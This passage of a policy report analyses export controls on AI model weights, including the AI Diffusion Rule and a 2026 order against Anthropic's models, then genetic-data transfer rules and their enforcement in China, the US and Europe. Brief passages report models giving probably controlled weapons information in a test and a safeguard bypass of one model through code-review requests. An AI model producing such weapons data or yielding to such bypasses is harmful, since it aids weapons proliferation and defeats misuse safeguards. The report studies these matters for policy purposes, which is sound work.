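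A foreign user who gets controlled information out of a chatbot leaves even less evidence, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. In a test the article reports, the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading US developers plain questions about several kinds of weapons. Every model gave information that probably counts as controlled defence data in at least one category, though nobody checked the answers by building anything. The article argues that the developer is the exporter in such cases and could face civil penalties even if a user had tricked the model.

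### A control number for model weights

A government can avoid arguments about what is "required" by putting the weights themselves on its control list. The United States did this in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most US export controls, added an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models.

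The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Like the limit of 100 genomes in the Data Security Program (DSP), this threshold is an indirect measure of danger. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, but an efficient developer might build a better model below the threshold than a wasteful one builds above it.

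Open-weight models were exempt regardless of size. This made some sense, because nobody can license the movement of a file that anyone may download. But it let a developer who needed permission to send weights to one customer in Brazil release them to everyone, including people in China, without permission. The DSP has a similar gap for models that developers give away.

BIS said advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. It focused on weights because a model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to work out, whereas training new weights is much harder. BIS said that sending weights abroad, even to an ally, increased the risk of theft, but it accepted that American developers might need to store models overseas to serve foreign customers well.

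The rule therefore required a licence for every destination, with exceptions. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let companies headquartered in listed favoured countries receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met specified security standards. The facility could not be in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

The rule also applied to some weights that had never been in the United States. A company in Paris that trained a large enough closed model on controlled American chips would have needed a US licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. Fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose) would not have removed that requirement. American cloud companies that helped foreign-owned firms train such models were supposed to ask whether those firms planned to export the weights.

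Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule. It stopped enforcing the rule but left ECCN 4E091 in the regulations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule removed the entry on 19 November 2026. No company ever had to comply with the entry, so we can learn little from it about whether a licence requirement would keep weights out of China.

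### Chips are easier to control

The rule that removed the control on weights also tightened the controls on chips. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop them from using such rentals to get around the limits on shipping chips to China.

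Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between several buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get one.

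BIS dealt with remote access here by regulating the chip. The Chinese customer's work crosses the border electronically, but the licence depends on a physical object. Inspectors can count chips, and a thief who takes one can't copy it. Neither is true of model weights that fit on a portable drive.

This suggests that officials find hardware easier to control, but they had other reasons for the change. Morrison Foerster mentions worldwide attention to chip smuggling and the prospect of tough questions from Congress. Chip controls also have gaps, since BIS needed a new rule to deal with data centres in third countries.

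### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic had two new models built on the same weights. Mythos 5 was very good at finding flaws in software, and only selected organisations could use it. Fable 5 added safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic released it to the public on 9 June. US export controls followed, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as their first known use on a particular leading AI model.

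Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a named item, without a public rule or a comment period. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used them fairly regularly for chip exports to China. This one required a licence to send either model abroad or make it available to any foreign national, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Permanent US residents did not count as foreign. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

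Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Checking people as they logged in wouldn't have been enough, because other companies had built the models into their own software and had some foreign staff. The DSP would have been easier to follow, because its rules depend mainly on where people live and whom they work for.

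The government's reason for acting is still disputed. The letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. It did not mention cybersecurity. Yet Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces the bypass to researchers at Amazon.

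Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It adds that a demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions another possible reason for the directive. According to a report from a single source, officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. Anthropic said that the government had never raised this concern.

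Anthropic had already refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. EFF, an American digital rights group, suggested that the order might be a further punishment, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, given what the models could reportedly do. But it says that using this concern to justify a ban on every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

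More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

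On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Engadget cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them proactively.

### Does using a model count as an export?

The order's legal basis was weak as applied to ordinary customers. Under US rules, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. A Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a considerable stretch to call that a release of the model.

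BIS's earlier statements support this view. In 2016 it said that potential access to technology was not in itself a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it treated the use of software on a remote server as outside export controls, and industry has relied on those opinions since. Mayer Brown adds that Congress is considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

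The government could reply that a rival may copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access gives away much of what the weights would. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules on deemed exports leave object code out. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be far more useful to a rival than reconstructed source code, but that is a better argument for changing the law than for reading the existing law so broadly.

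In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible. He suggested, among other things, treating an individual answer as technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models and did not identify any such answers or items. The government had a much better case for restricting Anthropic employees who handled the weights directly.

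The Justice Department avoided this problem in the DSP by defining access to include the ability to read data. The Commerce Department had no comparable definition for AI models. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to annul the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left a court little to decide.

### Added risk or mere capability?

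Hoefer sees two possible theories behind a control like this. Under the first, the control depends on whether a model would let an adversary do something the adversary couldn't already do with other tools. Under the second, it depends only on whether the model has a dangerous ability, even if many models share it.

Anthropic's defence relied on added risk, meaning the risk a model poses beyond that of other available models. If any competent model can find the same software flaws, withdrawing one model does little to stop a Chinese intelligence service and deprives American defenders of a useful tool. A standard based on added risk would justify few controls, but officials would have to know what every other model in the world can do and keep that knowledge up to date.

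A test based on capability is simpler to apply, and its supporters make a serious argument that waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late, because a government can't recall an ability that has spread. But almost every leading model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. Anthropic said that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

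The June order did not follow either theory consistently. The models could do the same things on 30 June as on 12 June, so a strict capability test would have kept the order in place. In withdrawing it, Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. That wording suggests the company's new commitments were the reason, although officials never published a standard that another developer could meet. Hoefer notes that a government testing centre already examines leading models before release, so the government still lacks only a rule linking particular results to particular restrictions.

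ECCN 4E091 had combined the two theories more openly. It used a training threshold as a rough measure of capability, and it exempted open weights on the idea that controlling something already public achieves little.

### China's list of restricted technologies

China's commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 they added several AI techniques to those requiring a licence, including methods for recommending content to people based on their data. The US government was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the change gave the Chinese government a say over whether the sale could include the app's recommendation algorithm.

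When the American and Chinese governments agreed on the outline of a TikTok deal in September 2025, Chinese officials said that it included licensing the algorithm and that they would review the technology exports involved. A new joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026, with plans to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. The same month, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, complied with the rules on technology exports.

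The catalogue has given officials influence over particular deals, but it has not kept model weights in China, as Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 showed. China controls its population's genomes much more tightly than the weights of some of its best AI models.

### Grading biological data by risk

A model that can help design a virus may have learned from data that no privacy law protects. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels and controlling it according to what a model could learn from it.

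| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Only for people whose identity has been verified |
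| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure environment |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening beforehand, in a secure environment |

The proposal is based on early evidence that this data affects what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, the DNA model discussed earlier, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained it further on human virus sequences. This improved its predictions of sequences outside its training data and of which changes would help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

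That experiment also shows that leaving data out of an open-weight model gives little protection while the data is easy to find elsewhere, because anyone with the skill and computing power can train the model on it later. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to restrict dangerous data before AI developers can get it. They would also stop researchers from taking raw weights out of the secure environment if the model was trained on highly hazardous data. The European Health Data Space may also keep some models inside a secure environment, but its purpose is to protect patients.

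An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get a decision within a fixed time and could appeal. The deadline and right of appeal are meant to address complaints about the National Institutes of Health, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and whose refusals are hard to challenge.

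The plan covers only newly created data, so it would not restrict the virus genomes already in public databases. It also assumes that the greatest danger comes from laboratory measurements of what a virus does, such as how tightly it binds to human cells. Some models already use a virus's genetic sequence alone to predict how well it will thrive. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels would need redrawing if that approach keeps improving.

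The plan would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because scientists then need to share data quickly. This wouldn't help if a board took weeks to agree to it. The plan also depends on every country with major biological laboratories adopting similar rules, since a dataset posted openly in one is available in all of them.

The general idea has fairly broad support. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. It will be harder to agree on which virus measurements belong at level 3.

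### Are model weights free speech?

In the 1990s, the mathematics student Daniel Bernstein sued over American export controls on software, arguing that they violated the First Amendment. The State Department had refused him permission to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. A district court and then an appeals panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case and never ruled on it, but other courts have followed the reasoning.

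EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. Rozenshtein had already rejected the comparison for weights in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, he argues, but nobody can read billions of numbers and understand what a model will do. Weights mainly control how a machine acts. He cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's point that a new padlock isn't speech, even though handing one over may be the best way to explain it.

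Governments can sometimes regulate code even when it counts as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did.

Rozenshtein's argument is persuasive for weights, although weights, like scientific data, can be unreadable and still have scientific value. A court that protected weights for that reason might also have to protect files of DNA sequences. That would threaten the Justice Department's position that the DSP may restrict genomes because they express nothing.

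The Bernstein case fits the Fable order poorly, because Bernstein wanted to publish a program and Anthropic was keeping its weights secret. The model's users have a better First Amendment claim than Anthropic does. Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game just because nobody can read its machine code, and that limits on weights might violate the First Amendment if they stopped people from using a model. ECCN 4E091 avoided much of this dispute because it didn't cover published weights. A government that tried to stop American developers from publishing weights would probably have to defend the ban in court.

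## Are the genetic data rules enforced, and do they keep the data in?

Controls on model weights have almost no enforcement record, so the evidence has to come from the older rules on genetic data, and there is little of it. China published six penalties in 2018, and later cases are hard to trace. The US Justice Department appears not to have brought any public cases under its Data Security Program (DSP), and Europe's largest fines concern data on social media users and taxi drivers rather than genetic data. There is even weaker evidence on whether the rules kept the data from rival states.

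### China's six published penalties

In October 2018 China's science ministry published penalty decisions against five companies and a hospital. Fieldfisher's *Analysis of China's New Regulations for Human Genetic Resources* dates them to between 2015 and 2018, so some had been unpublished for years.

| Organisation | Decided | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Huashan Hospital in Shanghai | 2015 | Ran a genetic study with Oxford University without permission |
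| BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen | 2015 | Took part in the same study |
| WuXi AppTec, a research contractor | 2016 | Sent 5,165 samples of human serum abroad, labelled as dog plasma |
| AstraZeneca's Chinese arm | 2018 | Passed samples to two other companies without permission |
| Amoy Diagnostics in Xiamen and a Beijing unit of the contractor Quintiles | 2018 | Apparently received AstraZeneca's samples |

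Morgan Lewis' *China to Promulgate More Rules to Expedite Approvals for Genetic Resources Administration* dates the BGI decision to 7 September 2015, though Fieldfisher puts it in 2016. The Morgan Lewis article describes the case as China's first penalty for sending genetic information abroad unlawfully. According to Instrument Business Outlook, a trade newsletter, the ministry accused BGI and the hospital of posting the information online. The ministry's genetic resources office investigated, but it is unclear what prompted the investigation. If the information was online, officials may have come across it there.

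The ministry told the hospital to stop the research and destroy its samples and data, except for data that had already gone overseas, according to Shine's *Human genetic material was illegally exported*. The exception was realistic, because Chinese officials can't delete files in Oxford. The ministry's draft penalty procedure, published in November 2022, set the same limit for all cases by applying only to conduct inside China, according to Gu, You and Zheng of the law firm Han Kun. In practice, the Chinese partner bears the risk when a joint project goes wrong.

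The AstraZeneca case involved no export. The company had permission to collect the samples, which it wanted to use to develop tests for inherited breast cancer risk. It then gave them to firms in Xiamen and Beijing, and said it hadn't known this needed separate approval. Half of the six penalties therefore seem to concern a transfer within China.

The sanctions were fairly mild. *BGI denies risk concerning DNA sequencing data leakage* (Lee, 2018) calls them fines, but Shine reports only a warning for AstraZeneca. The ministry also barred BGI and Huashan from new international genetic research until they had corrected the problems, which could easily do more harm than a fine to an organisation that needs a licence for each project. The 2019 Regulation added much larger financial penalties. Foreign parties that illegally collect genetic resources or send them abroad now face fines of up to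 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), or up to ten times their illegal income if that income exceeds 1 million yuan.

Publicity may have added to BGI's punishment. Lee reports that the company's shares fell to a record low of about 50 yuan after the ministry published the decision, although Chinese shares in general were also falling that month. The ministry had imposed the penalty three years before publishing it, so a lack of published cases is weak evidence that there are none.

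The ministry can also withdraw a licence. In February 2018 it cancelled two joint projects (Liao 2018, *Data Outflow Fears Spur China's Sci-Tech Agency to Kill 2 Human-Gene Projects*). One was a study of psychosis by Shanghai Jiaotong University and the University of California, Los Angeles, and the other was a study of depression by Peking University and Oxford. According to Chen and Song, the authority gave no specific reasons and "confiscated" the genomic data that the projects had exported. It is hard to see how officials could have checked that the foreign partners kept no copies.

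By late 2022, Gu, You and Zheng thought the ministry's enforcement had become more active and more detailed. There are few named cases from after 2018, so outsiders can't easily check this. The National Health Commission has run the system since 2024, and its record on penalties is even less visible.

### Twenty months without a public American case

The DSP's main bans took effect on 8 April 2025. By early December 2026, the Justice Department had apparently announced no civil penalty, settlement or prosecution under the rule. In May 2026, its web page on the program listed regulations, guidance and press releases, but no enforcement cases.

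Lawyers have described enforcement of the rule very differently. In late 2025, a former official from the section that enforces it said in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Data Transfer Rule Gives In-House Counsel Few Guideposts* that a government shutdown could slow investigations in a program that had no test cases yet. By August 2026, Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), in *Act before the notice arrives*, were warning companies that "enforcement is active", but they named only private lawsuits and no action by the department. Law firms that sell compliance advice have an interest in making enforcement sound aggressive, so the claim needs an actual enforcement case to support it.

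The department may still have investigations under way. A Treasury program that restricts American investment in some Chinese technology took effect in January 2025, three months before the DSP. According to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026), the Treasury issued the program's first penalty, of $200,000, in July 2026 and announced it only in October, so a first DSP case in 2027 would be slow but not extraordinary.

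Other parts of the government have been more active. In June 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it was reviewing clinical trials that sent Americans' living cells to China for genetic engineering. It blamed the DSP's exemption for clinical trials and said that new trials without proper consent and domestic handling of the material would not go ahead. In *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers*, Epstein Becker Green interprets this as pressure on companies not to use an exemption the law gives them. In October 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred the researchers it funds from sending most human samples from Americans to the six countries, however small the grant.

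In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee wrote to five large American drug companies to ask about data security and ethics in their trials in China. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Rule* (2026) describes the letters as part of an investigation, and they impose no penalty.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces PADFAA, the separate 2024 law on data brokers. On 9 February 2026 it sent warning letters to 13 brokers, whose names it did not release, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026). The letters concerned products that reveal whether someone serves in the armed forces, not genomic data. The FTC urged the brokers to review their practices and mentioned penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but said that receiving the letter did not imply illegal conduct.

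### Lawsuits that borrow the rule

The DSP gives private citizens no right to sue, but since September 2025 several have tried to use it through the federal wiretap law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. That law lets someone intercept a communication if one party to it consents. A website counts as a party to a person's visit, so its consent normally protects an advertising company that records the visit. The protection does not apply if the company intercepts the data in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). The plaintiffs argue that sending the data to a Chinese company in breach of the DSP is such a crime or tort.

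A federal court in Illinois accepted this theory for the first time on 16 June 2026, in *Baker v. Index Exchange*. Index Exchange is a Canadian company that runs automated auctions for online ads. The plaintiff alleges that it matched visitors' browsing data with identifying details and passed the results to Temu, a Chinese-linked shopping platform. Judge Kennelly refused to dismiss the case and held that the Canadian company could be liable for what its US staff had done, as Morrison Foerster's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of the DOJ Bulk Sensitive Data Regulations* explains.

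The court has not decided whether anyone broke the DSP. It left open whether the data reached the bulk threshold, whether Temu is a covered person and whether Index Exchange intercepted the "contents" of a communication. Ropes & Gray's *Federal District Court Allows Bulk Data Rule-Based Class Claim to Proceed* (2026) found that no other suit of this kind had got past a motion to dismiss by July.

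Several other suits were pending. In August, a California court had not yet ruled on a motion to dismiss a suit against the advertising company Xandr. *DOJ Bulk Data Rule May Present Avenue for ECPA Claims, Lawyers Say* (Thompson, 2026) describes another suit, which accuses the computer maker Lenovo of sending identifiers of more than 100,000 website visitors to its Chinese parent without the required security measures. Law360's *Google Data Sharing With Temu Violates DOJ Rule, Suit Says* describes a similar claim against Google, and the California court has combined it with related cases.

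The wiretap law provides damages of $100 a day or $10,000 per person, whichever is greater, so a successful class of 100,000 people could in theory claim $1 billion. The DSP's maximum civil penalty for a small deal is $377,700. The risk of a class action gives advertising companies a reason to take the rule seriously even if the Justice Department never contacts them.

None of these cases concerns genetic data, probably because transfers of it are harder for outsiders to see. Advertising trackers run partly in the visitor's own browser, where an outsider can record which companies receive data, but a contract between a hospital and a sequencing laboratory is private. The suits may still affect genetic data, because some defendants argue that the whole rule exceeds the president's emergency powers. A dispute about shopping advertisements could therefore produce the first ruling on whether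 the government may use those powers to ban the sale of DNA data.

### Europe's fines

European regulators have imposed far larger penalties than either China or the United States. The three biggest for unlawful transfers are these.

| Company | Regulator and date | Fine | Destination | How the case began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ireland, May 2023 | €1.2 billion | United States | A complaint by the campaigner Max Schrems and the court cases that followed |
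| TikTok | Ireland, May 2025 | €530 million, of which €485 million was for the transfers | China | The regulator's own inquiry, opened in 2021 |
| Uber | Netherlands, August 2024 | €290 million | United States | Complaints from French drivers |

All three fines concern everyday commercial data, though Uber's files included medical information about some drivers. No regulator has imposed a comparable fine for sending genomes abroad. Hospitals and universities move much less data than Meta does and have less money to pay a fine, so regulators have weaker reasons to pursue them.

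TikTok's case is the most relevant to China. The Irish regulator found that staff in China could read European users' data remotely, and it treated that access as a transfer. It also found that TikTok had not shown that the data had protection equivalent to the EU's. A European hospital that lets a partner in Shanghai view patients' records on a server in Milan should expect regulators to treat that as a transfer too.

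During the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it did not store European users' data in China. In April 2025, weeks before the decision, it admitted that it had found some there in February. The regulator was well funded and had spent more than three years on the inquiry, but had not discovered the storage itself. It opened a second inquiry into the storage that July.

The fines, including a record one, did not keep much data in Europe. The companies contested them, and Ireland's regulator can't collect a fine while an appeal is pending. TikTok was also ordered to suspend its transfers to China, but in late 2025 Ireland's High Court let them continue until it decided the company's appeal. The case against Meta lost much of its practical effect in July 2023, when the Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework and gave the company a new legal basis for sending data to the United States.

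### How breaches come to light

Most of the known breaches involve an organisation that was already dealing with the state. AstraZeneca had a licence, so officials could compare what it did with its samples to what the licence allowed. The FDA can review trials that send cells to China because companies have to apply to it before starting them. NIH can question the researchers it funds. In each case the authority has a record of the organisation, and the organisation needs the authority's approval for its next project.

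Publication helps in a similar way, because scientists who want credit for their work put their names, institutions and methods in journals, and often deposit the data in a public archive. Companies list clinical trials in public registries, usually with the hospitals taking part. A congressional committee can use a registry to find trials in China without a warrant or an informer. These records don't help to find someone who doesn't want to publish.

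Customs officers can stop physical samples, but not data. They can open and test a shipment of serum labelled as dog plasma, for example. Chen and Song report that the Chinese authorities also ran nationwide campaigns in 2011 and 2013 to find foreign collaborations that lacked permission or broke the rules. Officials can run such campaigns because most institutions that collect genetic samples are hospitals, universities and companies with known addresses.

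The DSP's audits are less useful to the government, which sees the reports only if it asks for them. A company that ignores the rule is unlikely to audit itself, and the audits don't cover bulk genomic deals. The requirement to report rejected offers might reveal a Chinese buyer that approaches several American companies, if at least one of them refuses and tells the department.

Whistleblowers can reveal transfers that leave no public record. In September 2025 the Justice Department set up a formal way to report DSP violations, with financial rewards. For example, an engineer may be the only person able to report that a contractor in Shenzhen can open the company's genome files. This method depends on an insider willing to report, but it can work even if the organisation is unlicensed, little known and publishes nothing.

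UK Biobank learned that its participants' data had leaked because sellers advertised it on a Chinese marketplace. An intelligence service that obtained the same files would have no reason to advertise them. The recorded cases therefore probably overrepresent careless researchers and companies, and underrepresent the people whom national security rules are mainly meant to stop.

### Tests sold abroad

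A government that wants genetic data can get it lawfully in several ways. When the Justice Department launched the DSP's compliance guidance in April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche asked why an adversary would bother hacking when it could buy data on the open market or make a company under its control hand it over (*Justice Department Implements Critical National Security Program to Protect Americans' Sensitive Data*, 2025).

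BGI, the company that China penalised in 2015, sells a prenatal test called NIFTY, which checks a pregnant woman's blood for signs of Down's syndrome and similar conditions in the fetus. In July 2021 Reuters reported that more than eight million women had taken BGI's prenatal tests worldwide, that the company had developed the test with the Chinese military, and that it used leftover blood and genetic data for research. NIFTY was on sale in at least 52 countries, though not in the United States. BGI did not disclose how many of the women lived outside China.

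In 2018 BGI researchers and their colleagues published a study of 141,431 Chinese women based on prenatal test data. The test covers about a tenth or less of each woman's genome, but with so many women the researchers could link genetic variants to traits such as height. The privacy policy for NIFTY, BGI's prenatal test, allowed the company to share data directly relevant to China's national security or defence.

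Misuse of foreign women's data is only an allegation. Reuters found no evidence that BGI had broken its privacy agreements or the law. BGI denied developing the test with the military. It said that the authorities had never asked it for data on national security grounds and that it had never provided any.

The American rule would not have prevented these sales. It protects data about Americans, so it doesn't cover a clinic in Warsaw that sends a Polish patient's blood to a BGI laboratory. European privacy law applies to the clinic's transfer but can allow it with the right contract and safeguards. A Chinese company can build a large collection of European DNA this way without stealing anything or breaking an export ban.

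### Hacking, open data and resale

In 2019 the Justice Department charged members of a China-based hacking group with breaking into Anthem, an American health insurer, and stealing data on nearly 79 million people. The files contained names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, but apparently no genetic data. The indictment did not accuse the group of working for the Chinese government.

The best-known theft of genetic data has no established link to a state. In 2023 someone used passwords leaked from other websites to enter about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, an American ancestry testing company. Through those accounts, a feature that matches relatives exposed information about 6.9 million customers. Sellers advertised lists of people with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry. For most of the victims, the theft exposed ancestry details and family connections but not full genetic results.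 Britain's privacy regulator later fined the company £2.31 million for poor security. The DSP's ban on deals would not have prevented the theft, because the thief broke into accounts rather than buying the data.

Some genomes don't need to be stolen because scientists have already published them. The 1000 Genomes Project, an international catalogue of human variation, put data on 2,504 people online for anyone to download. More than 300 of them gave their samples in the United States, three times the number that makes a commercial deal illegal under the DSP. About 300 others gave theirs in China, so foreigners can also get some of the data that Chinese law restricts. These collections are too small to replace a national biobank, and they contain no medical histories.

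The DSP's contract clause is supposed to prevent resale through a third country. No public case shows American genomes reaching China this way. But the department would usually learn of a resale only if the American seller discovered or suspected it, and the seller has little chance of noticing what a foreign customer does with a copied file.

### When the company itself is for sale

Buying a company can be simpler than buying its data. The Chinese company BGI acquired Complete Genomics, a Californian sequencing company, in 2013 after the US government's foreign investment committee cleared the deal. Two years later, a Chinese drug services group bought NextCODE Health, an American company that analysed genomes. These purchases don't prove that Americans' data went to the Chinese state.

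The committee became stricter, and in 2019 it forced iCarbonX, a Chinese company, to give up its majority stake in PatientsLikeMe, an American website where patients share details of their illnesses. By then, iCarbonX had held the stake for about two years.

23andMe filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025, with genetic data on about 15 million customers as its main asset. The DSP took effect 16 days later, and from then on it would have been illegal to sell the database to a covered person, such as a Chinese company. Regeneron, an American drug company, first won an auction with a bid of $256 million. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it with $305 million and took over in July.

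The data therefore stayed with an American owner, but the DSP contributed little to that outcome. No Chinese bidder came close to winning, and American buyers were willing to pay. More than two dozen states had sued to stop the sale without customers' consent, but their objection was about privacy and would have applied equally to any American buyer. A harder test of the DSP would be a failing company whose only serious offer came from a foreign buyer with Chinese investors just below the 50 percent limit.

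### Measuring denial

Hardly any research tries to measure whether these rules have denied anyone genetic data. A count of penalties can't show this, because it leaves out undetected breaches. To measure it properly, researchers would need to know what a targeted state held before the rule, what it obtained afterwards and what it would have obtained without the rule. Intelligence agencies may know some of this about each other, but they don't publish it.

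NIH's decision in April 2025 to close its controlled-access databases to the six countries offers the best chance to measure whether such rules keep data in. Scientists in China can no longer get access through the normal procedure, and the databases keep records of approved users, so researchers could count how many Chinese papers used those datasets before and after the change. The count would miss scientists who don't publish, and copies downloaded before April 2025 may still be in use.

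The answer also depends on what the data is for. A Chinese drug company looking for genes involved in diabetes can study patients in China, so losing access to American genomes may slow the project and make its data less varied, but will rarely stop it. An intelligence service that wants to identify or blackmail a particular American official cannot use Chinese patients' data instead, though a single stolen file might be enough.

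## What have the rules cost research and medicine?

Some scientists have clearly lost access to data because of these rules. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred researchers in China and five other countries from its controlled databases, and a Finnish institute had earlier stopped sending patient data to an American diabetes study. It is much harder to say how much research such losses prevented. The most striking figure, a 58 percent fall in Chinese licences in a single year, probably reflects paperwork more than any change in research.

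### Did Chinese research with foreigners collapse?

In *Statistic tells*, Song, Liu and Meng (2025) counted the licences that China's science ministry and health commission published from January 2021 to December 2024.

| Licences | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting genetic resources | 1,966 | 2,090 | 1,427 | 251 |
| Keeping a collection | 63 | 80 | 92 | 82 |
| Sending samples abroad | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
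| International research | 3,661 | 4,729 | 3,853 | 1,871 |
| Total | 5,690 | 6,900 | 5,382 | 2,214 |
| Revocations and voluntary withdrawals | 317 | 309 | 203 | 236 |

The fall from 2023 to 2024 was 58.9 percent. The 58.4 percent in the study's summary was calculated from a misprinted total for 2023.

The 2023 Implementing Rules changed which projects needed a licence, so the fall in licences does not by itself show that the Rules held back research. Collection licences account for more than a third of the fall, and most of them probably disappeared for administrative reasons, not because hospitals did less research. The Rules raised the threshold for population studies, so fewer of them needed a licence. In September 2023 officials also confirmed that a joint project with an international research licence or a trial filing no longer needed a separate collection licence, as Gu, You and colleagues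 (2023) explained in *新规速评*.

The fall in international research licences, from 3,853 to 1,871, is harder to dismiss. Song and colleagues point out that the Rules also excluded some kinds of data, such as medical images, and let lower-risk drug trials use a filing instead of a licence. Their study doesn't count filings, so its figures omit any trial that switched to one.

A single trial can account for several licences. Kong, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and suggestions for human genetic resource management*, examined 1,276 approvals for international projects at Peking University Cancer Hospital between July 2019 and June 2023. Of these, 345 were for new projects and 931 were for changes to existing ones. Trials aimed at getting a product approved averaged about three changes each. If the national figures count changes in the same way, moving one such trial to the filing route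 could remove about four licences from the statistics. Kong and colleagues expected some of the hospital's approvals to become filings under the new Rules.

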